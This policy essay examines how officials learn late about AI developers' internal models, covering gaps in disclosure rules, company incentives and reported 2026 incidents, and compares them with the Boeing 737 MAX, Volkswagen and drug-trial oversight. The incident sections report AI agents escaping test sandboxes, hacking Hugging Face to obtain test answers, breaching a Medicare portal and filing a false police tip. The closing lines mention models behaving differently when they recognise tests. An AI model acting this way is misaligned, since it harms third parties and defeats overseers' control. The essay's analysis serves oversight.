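The second gap is *scope ambiguity*. Many rules exempt research and apply when a company "deploys" a system or puts it on the market. Using a model to help build its successor is both research and valuable work for the company, so a developer can honestly call it either research or deployment. Deployment may also have no clear start date. A few engineers try the model, more join them, someone connects it to the company's code, and eventually a whole department depends on it. Rules that explicitly mention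 internal use can have the same weakness if they don't specify how much use counts.

Kwon and Casper's remaining gap, *static compliance*, arises because regulators assess a model at one moment but the company keeps changing it. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February retraining it every day, connecting it to new tools and changing how staff use it. By March the system may be far more capable, and staff may have made several specialised versions that are each changing in different ways. But if the company decides what counts as a significant change, and considers each step separately, it never has to report one.

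A company can improve a model substantially without having to report it if the rule compares each new version only with the one before. Suppose the company must report any improvement of 10% or more, and its model improves by 2% a week. No weekly change has to be reported, yet after 13 weeks the model is about 29% better. If the rule instead compared each version with the last one *reported*, the company would have to file after five weeks. Real capabilities don't fit on a single scale, and a model may improve at programming while staying the same at biology. Even so, much of the problem comes from the choice of which earlier version to compare against.

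Fixed reporting dates help, but between reports officials rely on information that is going out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) shows mathematically that two people can end up with unequal information just because they looked at the same changing thing at different times, even if both saw it perfectly. Even a flawless quarterly report could leave officials up to three months behind the developer's staff, which is longer than the America First Policy Institute's estimate of how far public models lag behind internal ones.

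### Why companies keep quiet

A company's most obvious motive for withholding information from the government is to protect trade secrets from competitors. Information given to an agency can reach competitors if someone leaks it, a hacker steals it, or a transparency law requires the agency to publish it. These risks are real enough to make a company's lawyers cautious, whether or not they justify confidentiality.

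Security also gives companies a reason to withhold information from the government, since each person who knows about an unreleased model is another target for spies. This is a good reason to withhold the weights and the details of the company's defences, which officials rarely need, but a weaker reason to withhold the existence of a dangerous model, particularly from a government that would have to help protect it.

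Competition can make a company want to keep a tool to itself. AI Frontiers reports that Google's engineers use an internal-only coding assistant, "Gemini for Google", trained on the company's own data. Google has not hidden the assistant's existence, so a company can keep a tool from rivals without keeping the government ignorant. But a company may fear that telling officials will slow it down while a rival that says less carries on. The export controls of June 2026 showed how quickly the government could act on what it learned about a model's safeguards. This fear may be why some developers would accept a legal duty to disclose while saying little voluntarily, since a rule that binds every company does not put the most candid at a disadvantage. AI Frontiers notes that at least one leading company has called for mandatory disclosure.

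Legal liability can also discourage developers from informing the government. If a developer tells an agency in writing that its model is dangerous, continues to use it, and somebody is hurt, the victim's lawyers may be able to use that document to show that the company knew. Heavier penalties for silence can backfire. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a later paper in which Dye considered sellers who must compensate buyers for having withheld bad news, and found that higher damages could lead to less disclosure. A common explanation is that damages insure buyers, who will then pay more for a product whose seller says nothing, and this makes silence more profitable. *Damages and Materiality* also describes a more recent model in which sellers do reveal the very worst news, because hiding it would harm their reputation too much.

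The insurance effect probably does not fully carry over to AI oversight. A government is not buying the model at a price it can adjust, and the people a secret model might harm have not agreed to anything. A fine paid to the state would not insure them. But Dye's result is a good reason to work out how companies would respond to a penalty before assuming a bigger one will produce more information.

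An executive could act on these motives in good faith. One who believes that the company is careful, that its rivals are not, and that officials in Washington leak secrets could decide that the responsible choice is to tell the government as little as possible.

### What the state can take in

Officials might not be able to use full disclosure even if they got it. Kwon and Casper say that to examine internal systems, a government body would need secure facilities, expert staff and procedures for protecting commercial secrets, all of which take time to set up. They add that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already manage something similar.

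Money is one constraint. AI Frontiers put the cost of training a frontier model at close to $1 billion in 2025. CAISI's entire annual budget is $10 million, about a hundredth of that. An agency only has to test models, which takes far less computing power than training them. But it is still expensive to thoroughly test a model that works for hours at a time, and to repeat the test often enough to catch rare behaviour. An agency without its own computers has to ask to use the developer's.

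Low pay makes it hard for governments to hire people who can interpret the results. The ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at about $195,000 a year in 2025, while frontier developers offer experienced researchers several times as much, including shares. Some specialists accept the lower salary because they want to do public work, but an agency that depends on them will probably stay small, and the companies it oversees will keep trying to hire them.

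Security clearance rules obstruct the exchange of information in both directions. A government weapons scientist may know which answer from a model would be alarming but be forbidden to tell an engineer who has no clearance. AI Frontiers suggests that key staff at some developers might need clearances. New government recruits need them too, and the process often takes months. A model that was secret when they applied may be on sale to the public by the time they are cleared.

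AI Frontiers points out that the government knows more than any company about defending against foreign intelligence services. But knowing how spies steal a model is of limited help in judging whether the model is hiding its intentions.

A lack of staff also changes what a company chooses to send. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's data, and he found that the salesman could do best by reporting the most favourable items. An agency with time to study only ten of a hundred test results might therefore receive the ten most reassuring. Sensible officials would assume that the other ninety were no better than the worst of the ten, but they would not know whether those results were slightly worse or terrible. More staff might help them as much as a stronger duty to report.

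### When the company's own leaders don't know

A government usually learns about a developer through its executives, lawyers or policy staff, who can pass on only what they know. The incentives that keep a company quiet towards officials also exist inside it. A team that wants to launch on time has reason to present its test results favourably to the executives who will decide, and the executives may do the same with the board. Good security makes this worse by limiting how many people may know about a sensitive project. Kwon and Casper add that internal AI systems can call on one another and change the code that other systems rely on, so it may be hard to tell where one system ends and the next begins.

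OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a well-known example. Helen Toner, who sat on the company's board until November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that its members learned of the launch on Twitter. The board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and later used it. Altman has said he disagrees with Toner's recollection of events. The launch may not have seemed to need the board's attention, because OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview and outside developers had already been using closely related models for months.

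This was a public release, so the directors could discover it from social media. They could not have learned of an internal deployment that way. An official who asked one of them that month about OpenAI's plans could have received an honest answer that was no help, because the director had not been told about the release. Kwon and Casper mention personal liability for executives who *knowingly* misrepresent their internal systems as one way to enforce disclosure. This penalty would not apply to a director who did not know about a system, and it might encourage some executives not to ask.

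## When have officials learned late about AI systems?

Officials have usually learned late about AI incidents because the developers learned late. In the four cases from 2026 with dates precise enough to compare, the developer took longer to notice anything than officials then took to find out. But some developers could have noticed sooner. And in 2023, OpenAI knew about a break-in and reportedly chose not to tell the FBI.

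Most of these cases involve agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human help, which reached other people's computers during tests or training. The cases are on record partly because a break-in has an identifiable victim and date. If a company uses an unannounced model internally and it harms nobody, there is no incident to report, so these cases can't show how many such models officials don't know about.

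| Case | When it happened | Developer knew | Officials learned | Public learned | Delay to officials, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker enters OpenAI's internal messaging system | early 2023 | by April 2023 | OpenAI did not tell the FBI | July 2024 | no notice |
| Anthropic staff begin wide use of Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | same day | some before 7 April | 7 April 2026 | under 42 for government testers |
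| Claude models breach three organisations during tests | from April 2026 | 24 July | by 30 July | 30 July | 85–114 before Anthropic knew, up to 6 after |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems during a test | May 2026 | unknown | unknown | by late September | unknown |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 54 before OpenAI knew, 29 after |
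| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | attack by 16 July, OpenAI's role by 21 July | same dates | 9 before OpenAI knew, up to 1 after |
| Claude sends a false murder tip to a police website | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 before Anthropic knew, 9 after |
| Claude submits 19 US visa applications | August 2025 (some reports say 2026) | unknown | 8 October 2026 | 9 October | 403–433 (or 38–68) |
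| Claude submits one more visa application | May 2026 | unknown | 8 October 2026 | 9 October | 130–160 |

Ranges appear where only the month of an event is known. The ranges for the Anthropic breaches apply to the earliest breach. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

### The Medicare portal

Before dawn on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and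 retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. That was 83 days after the breach, which happened on 19 June Australian time (18 June in California). At most 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, and at least 29 passed afterwards.

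OpenAI may have needed some of those 29 days to establish what its agent had done, and finding one break-in among billions of runs is presumably harder than confirming it afterwards. Still, Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of the email, even though those days included a weekend and nobody opened the message for the first day and a half. OpenAI could have sent a short warning and supplied the details later. It published its full report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, two weeks after documenting the Medicare breach and two weeks before telling the Australians.

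The flaw was still there in September, when Services Australia checked. Anyone else who found it could have used it all summer, and for the last month of that period OpenAI knew about it while the agency that could repair it did not.

The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency found the email in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which exists to understand this kind of behaviour, did not hear until nine days after the email arrived, 92 days after the breach.

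Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes his complaint that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said he did not believe the agent had reached any personal information. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

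Parliament got the emails and texts on 23 November, 60 days after the announcement, because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. They showed that government staff had worried that OpenAI might go public before the government was ready. Without her request, the public would probably still think that only OpenAI had delayed.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with the usual safeguards off. According to OpenAI (2026), the models exploited an unknown flaw to escape their isolated test environment. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

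The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The company detected and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. On 16 July it published an account of the attack and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For several days, American law enforcement had a report of the attack but not the attacker's name, while OpenAI had not yet read the evidence in its own logs that identified the attacker.

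Accounts differ on how OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI said in a statement that its security team discovered the activity internally. Reuters' sources said that staff found the clues in the logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had gone public. Both versions can be true, though OpenAI's reflects better on the company. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were.

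*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected. Reuters dates their first contact to around 20 July. In Willison's account, OpenAI wrote again on 20 July to ask for help cancelling some Hugging Face passwords and keys it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

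OpenAI announced its role the next day. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI AI Hacked Hugging Face In Hours, Attack Could've Taken Humans Weeks*, a spokesperson said the company had informed law enforcement and other authorities, and one source said it had been in touch with the US government since discovering the breach. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). So officials heard quickly once OpenAI knew it was responsible.

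The delay is much longer if counted from the first warning sign. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* describes what the company's August report said about events in May. By 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, models under test had escaped to the open internet and an internal team had noticed. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond earlier. A duty to report only actual harm would not have covered the May escape, but a duty to report near misses might have. Even with such a report, officials might not have been able to prevent the attack, since OpenAI's own staff had the same information and did not prevent it.

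The attack also revealed the existence of a more capable, unreleased model that OpenAI had not disclosed. Metz and Stone report that this model did most of the work in the attack. OpenAI's account leaves open whether any official had heard of it before July. OpenAI called it an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release, so a rule requiring the company to notify the government before a release would not have applied.

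### Finding out by looking

On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that its review so far had found no other activity on the scale or severity of the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare breach had happened more than five weeks earlier, but OpenAI may not have discovered it yet, in which case the statement was honest. Even so, an Australian official who read it that day would have had less reason to check the Medicare portal.

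Anthropic's case suggests that some of these searches could have happened much earlier. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began examining its own security tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The company and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access.

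In the most serious incident, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The review covered 141,006 test runs, yet Anthropic needed only a day to find problems that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The company acknowledged that live monitoring of the test logs would have helped it find them sooner. When a developer says it didn't know about a problem, officials should therefore also ask how thoroughly it had checked.

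Anthropic then acted quickly. It notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, although it had not yet reached one of them, and it told the public on 30 July. Neither of the two it reached had noticed a break-in. The company's post does not mention notifying any government, so officials may have learned of the break-ins from the post. These organisations could not have called the police, as Hugging Face had, because they did not know anything had happened.

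A later review raised the count to four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four happened in tests built by the same partner and that Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

The company's interpretation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In its September assessment, Anthropic identified two recurring alignment problems: the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they would take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. It considered these more serious than similar behaviour in its earlier system cards. Officials who relied on the July account would have learned the facts promptly, but with a milder interpretation than the company later reached. This is a drawback of early reporting, though a small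 one if the developer sends a correction.

Much less is known about Google's case. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that a Gemini model gained access to three real companies' systems during testing in May 2026. It adds that Google was at least the fourth large developer that year, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, to admit that its models had got into real systems. Nobody can say whether Google was slow to tell officials without knowing when it discovered the breach and when it told them.

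### Visa forms and a murder tip

Anthropic widened its review beyond security tests and found milder cases in which Claude had used real websites in ways the company had not intended. On 8 October, the company told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. A department official said that staff had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

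The reported dates conflict. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) places 19 applications in August 2025 and the last in May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places all 20 in 2026, with the single application before the other 19. Aydogan gives no year but mentions August before May, which fits 2025 better. If 2025 is right, the State Department had the first batch for more than 13 months before learning where it came from, the longest delay in the table for any incident the developer reported. The incident was also one of the least harmful, so the length of a delay is a poor guide to how much it matters.

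The police case has firmer dates. On 18 July a Claude model in a test came across a website asking for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It submitted a made-up claim that someone matching a supposed description had been near the scene. A spam filter stopped the tip before detectives saw it. PJ Media reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The total delay of 81 days was almost the same as in Australia, but Anthropic took only nine days to report the incident after discovering it, compared with at least 29 for OpenAI.

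In both cases and in the Medicare breach, the agent acted on a government website, and the government didn't find out until the developer got in touch. Officials can't tell from an online form whether a person or a machine filled it in. Better security might have caught the Medicare intrusion, but probably not a plausible visa application.

### When the developer knew from the start

OpenAI knew about a 2023 intrusion into its internal messaging system well before officials could have. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from staff discussions, but had not reached the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI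 because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

That belief may well have been correct. But OpenAI made the judgement itself, although the FBI investigates foreign spies and was better equipped to make it. Officials did not know that the company had made this judgement, so they could not have corrected a mistake.

Anthropic knew from the start that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually capable. Governments that were not among the early testers learned about the model on the same day as the public, and could only then start asking for access.

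Officials have also heard about a model before the public did. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had tested and approved Claude Fable 5 before its release on 9 June, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The claim comes from one side of a dispute with the Commerce Department, which restricted exports of the model three days after the release. If the account is accurate, officials became alarmed only after the release, even though they had tested the model beforehand.

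### Did anyone have to report?

Few of these delays seem to have broken a clear rule. In early 2023, no American law specifically required a private AI company to tell the federal government that someone had stolen its technical secrets. That December, a rule took effect on reporting serious cyberattacks to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, but it applies to companies that file public accounts with the commission, and OpenAI did not.

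By 2026, California required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. All but one of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The visa forms and the murder tip fall well short of that, and the Medicare breach probably does too. The Hugging Face attack comes closest because OpenAI's models had evaded its restrictions, but lawyers could argue about whether the models had deceived anyone and whether the test was designed to provoke deception.

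Data-breach laws were little help, because they generally require whoever holds the data to report a breach. In the Medicare case, Services Australia held the data and did not know about the breach. Australia also had no dedicated AI safety law, though its government hopes to introduce one in 2027.

On 9 October, the day after Anthropic contacted the State Department, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies that notification was "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as the group's first "action". The statement included no penalty for failing to notify, and it came too late to apply to any of the delays in the table.

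Even a clear duty to report would have shortened the Medicare delay only a little. If California's 15-day limit had covered the breach and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery. The report would also have gone to an emergency office in California, and Australian officials would have had to wait for that office to pass it on.

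## How have companies in other industries kept regulators uninformed?

Boeing and Volkswagen each won approval for a product whose software the regulator did not properly understand. Boeing told one group of officials about an important change and left another group with the old description. Volkswagen wrote software that made cars that polluted too much pass an emissions test. Both regulators had left much of the checking to the companies, and the truth came out only after the products were in public use. In American drug trials, by contrast, the company must show the regulator its data before the first volunteer takes the drug.

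### Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It put larger engines on an old design that sits close to the ground, so engineers had to mount them further forward and higher. As a result, the nose tended to pitch up in a sharp, high-speed turn that pilots make in certification tests but would not expect to make with passengers. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

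Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the original version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was approved, test pilots found that it handled badly near a stall at low speed, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2021), in a settlement whose facts Boeing accepted, MCAS had originally worked only between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8 (60% to 80% of the speed of sound), but after the change it worked from Mach 0.2, which covers take-off and landing.

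The software could also act repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing had fitted an Air Force tanker with a version of MCAS that used at least two sensors and acted only once each time it was triggered.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft, knew that MCAS existed. Boeing told the committee that its employees had repeatedly identified the system by name, called it new, and let FAA staff observe the expanded version in test flights. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS, but it also found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which employees worried that emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name inside the company and describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older feature. The description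 was technically correct. The FAA's process produced 88 papers on particular features of the aircraft, but none dealt specifically with MCAS.

One part of the FAA decided whether the aircraft was airworthy, and another decided how much training its pilots needed. Boeing badly wanted the training group to require only "Level B", a few hours on a computer or tablet, because simulator training would have cost its customers far more. In June 2015, Boeing told the training group that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn. When Boeing later expanded the system, it told the airworthiness staff about the change but not the training group, which provisionally granted Level B in August 2016.

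Part of this may have been due to confusion within Boeing. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training group to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An FAA official who knew nothing of the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign, but he probably did not. In the Justice Department's account, he discovered the change in a simulator on 15 November and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". If so, he went more than seven months without knowing about a change that it was his job to tell the training group about.

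The pilot knew about the expansion from then on, and Boeing admitted that he and the colleague deliberately kept it from the training group. Although the company confessed to a conspiracy, neither man was ever convicted of it, and a jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022.

### What delegation did

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work for the agency. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. Boeing pays these authorised representatives, who are supposed to put the FAA's interests first.

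A Boeing employee approved the 2013 plan for describing MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Another, an engineer, asked in December 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could mislead the system, which is what happened in both 737 MAX crashes. Boeing also had a 2012 simulator result, which it repeated in internal documents for years, in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". Neither the engineer's question nor the simulator result reached the FAA, and according to the House committee that investigated the crashes, no rule specifically required Boeing to pass them on.

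The FAA initially kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last months before it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This is more worrying than if Boeing had broken the process, because enforcing the same process more strictly would not have helped much.

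On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX more than 20 times, and it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The crash revealed the problem, but the FAA let other 737 MAXs keep flying. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the model three days later, 135 days after the first crash and after every other civil aviation authority had done so.

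Better disclosure by Boeing would not have solved every problem. The committee described a separate dispute over whether debris from a failed engine could cut the aircraft's rudder cable. The FAA had the information on that question and understood it. At least 18 FAA officials, most of them technical specialists, recommended against accepting the design, but their managers overruled them.

### The penalty and the new rules

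Boeing's 2021 agreement with prosecutors cost it more than $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) reports that $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to a fund for the victims' families. The agreement blamed two employees for deceiving one FAA group. The House committee's criticism was much broader. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the committee's five main themes, which included production pressure, a "culture of concealment" and Boeing's influence over its own oversight.

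The prosecution then lasted five years and ended without a conviction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme. A judge rejected a plea deal that December. In May 2025, the department reached a new agreement not to prosecute, and the judge dismissed the charge that November. An appeals court turned down the families' challenges in 2026.

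Congress acted faster, passing a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can take control of important functions without a pilot's command. The law also gives the FAA a say in which company employees act on its behalf, and it limits delegation for new and critical features until the FAA has reviewed the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA now also uses panels of experts who look for novel designs that could fail catastrophically and check whether the right offices took part. According to a library guide from Union College, the FAA formed one panel to recertify the 737 MAX and another for the Boeing 777X.

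These changes deal with design, but the inspector general later found weaknesses in how the FAA oversees Boeing's production of aircraft, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's deception was deliberate from the start. In the 2000s the company wanted to sell Americans a clean diesel car. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and the United States strictly limited them to 0.07 grams per mile. According to the facts Volkswagen admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, staff working on a new engine realised around 2006 that they could not meet the limit and still build the car they thought customers would buy, so they designed software to cheat the emissions test.

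In the official laboratory test, the car's driven wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained in its September 2015 notice of violation that the software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official procedure, the car ran its emission controls fully. On the road it weakened them, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

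Volkswagen improved its cheating software after the cars had gone on sale. When parts of the exhaust system began to fail in 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads. They made the software better at using the steering wheel to distinguish tests from normal driving, and the company installed the new version in customers' cars, presenting it as a routine improvement.

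The official tests missed this for about six years because they were predictable. Manufacturers ran most certification tests themselves and sent in the results. The EPA repeated some of them in its own laboratory using the same procedure, so the software detected those tests too, and technicians who did everything correctly still got false results. The law also required manufacturers to declare any device that changed how the emission controls worked, but Volkswagen did not declare this one.

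American officials already knew that such software was possible. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines had settled claims that their engines ran cleanly in tests and less cleanly on the motorway. Afterwards, the EPA concentrated its road testing on heavy trucks, where it had caught cheating, and focused less on cars.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, helped expose Volkswagen's fraud while trying to show that diesel cars sold under strict American rules were clean on the road. It hired a team at West Virginia University, which in 2013 fitted three diesel cars with portable emissions equipment. The team drove them around California, and one of them as far as Seattle. The results, published in May 2014, showed a Volkswagen Jetta emitting 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat emitting 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, was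 generally within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in the California air regulator's laboratory.

Volkswagen took another 16 months to admit what it had done. It blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update that it claimed would solve the problem. California tested the updated cars and found little improvement. The admission came in September 2015, after regulators had made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Road measurements had revealed a problem, but regulators got the explanation by withholding an approval that the company needed.

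The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. Cars with larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit, brought the US total to about 590,000, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million. *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (Barrett et al., 2015) estimated that the US cars with smaller engines had emitted 36.7 million kilograms of excess nitrogen oxides, enough to cause about 59 early deaths. The death estimate comes from a model and has a wide margin of error. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, and buying back cars cost it much more.

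Regulators then made their tests harder to predict. Within a week of its notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under additional conditions found in normal driving. The European Union had been preparing road tests before the scandal and made them compulsory for new models from September 2017. It initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit in these tests. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

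### Drug trials: data first

Until Congress changed the law in 1962, a company in the United States could hand out an experimental medicine without notifying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This gap was much like the one that now exists for internal AI models. Around 1960, the company Richardson-Merrell gave thalidomide, an unapproved sedative that caused severe birth defects, to more than 1,000 American doctors for experimental use. The doctors gave it to some 20,000 patients.

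A company that wants to try a new drug on people must now file an investigational new drug application with the FDA. It may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects, and it has to keep reporting during the trial.

| When | What the company files |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the first human trial | animal results, composition and manufacture, trial plan, investigators' qualifications, any earlier human use |
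| before changing the plan in a way that affects safety | an amendment, except to remove an immediate danger |
| within 15 days of deciding that an event qualifies | serious, unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused, and worrying new findings from animals |
| within 7 days of learning of it | unexpected deaths or life-threatening reactions that the drug may have caused |
| every year | a summary of progress and safety |

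The FDA can stop a drug trial at any point. It also keeps a company's application to run one secret, and normally won't confirm that the application exists unless the company has made it public. The regulator can therefore have detailed information about a drug that competitors and the press don't know exists. This partly answers the objection that AI companies cannot tell officials about a model without telling everybody, although this arrangement depends on the agency's ability to keep a secret.

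Oversight of clinical trials still relies on honest reporting. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died four days after receiving an experimental gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. FDA investigators found that earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the researchers should have halted the trial and told the agency. Prosecutors later alleged that reports to the FDA had misrepresented the clinical findings. The university settled for about $517,000 in 2005 without admitting wrongdoing.

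The failure went beyond one university. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of this research and required its own reports, asked other teams for any harm they had seen in similar trials. It received 691 reports of serious events, only 39 of which had arrived on time. In 2000 the two agencies began to require plans for independent monitoring of gene therapy trials and to check more of them.

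| | Boeing | Volkswagen | Gene therapy trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the information | engineers, test pilots and, later, the pilots who dealt with the FAA | engineers and managers who knew about the software | the researchers |
| What the regulator relied on | briefings and delegated safety work | a predictable test and the company's declaration | the researchers' reports |
| What broke the secrecy | two crashes | road tests by outsiders, then a refusal to approve new models | a volunteer's death |
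| What changed | duty to disclose critical systems, limits on delegation | road tests and less predictable checks | monitoring plans and more inspections |

### How well do these cases fit AI?

In all three cases, the company or the researchers decided whether a fact was important enough to report. Boeing treated MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, Volkswagen did not treat its software as something it had to declare, and the Pennsylvania team did not treat serious reactions as a reason to stop. This discretion is the main danger of self-certification. A company can often test its own product better than the regulator could, but it should not also decide which results the regulator needs to see. AI developers have the same discretion when they judge whether a retrained model is different enough to report.

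A disclosure rule for AI should also specify who gets an update. The FAA's training group made its decision using a 2015 description that had become wrong by 2016, even though colleagues in the same agency had the correction. American oversight of AI is more scattered, so a developer could tell federal testers that a model has become better at cyberattacks without updating the summary it gave a state office last quarter. Requiring the company to correct its earlier statements to every office that received them would add very little work.

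The Volkswagen case fits less well, because the West Virginia researchers could get hold of the cars, whereas outside researchers cannot get hold of an undisclosed AI model. They would have to wait for something to escape from the company, as happened to Hugging Face, and would then be learning from an accident rather than a test. Even a model that officials are allowed to test may behave differently when it recognises the test, without anyone having programmed it to cheat.

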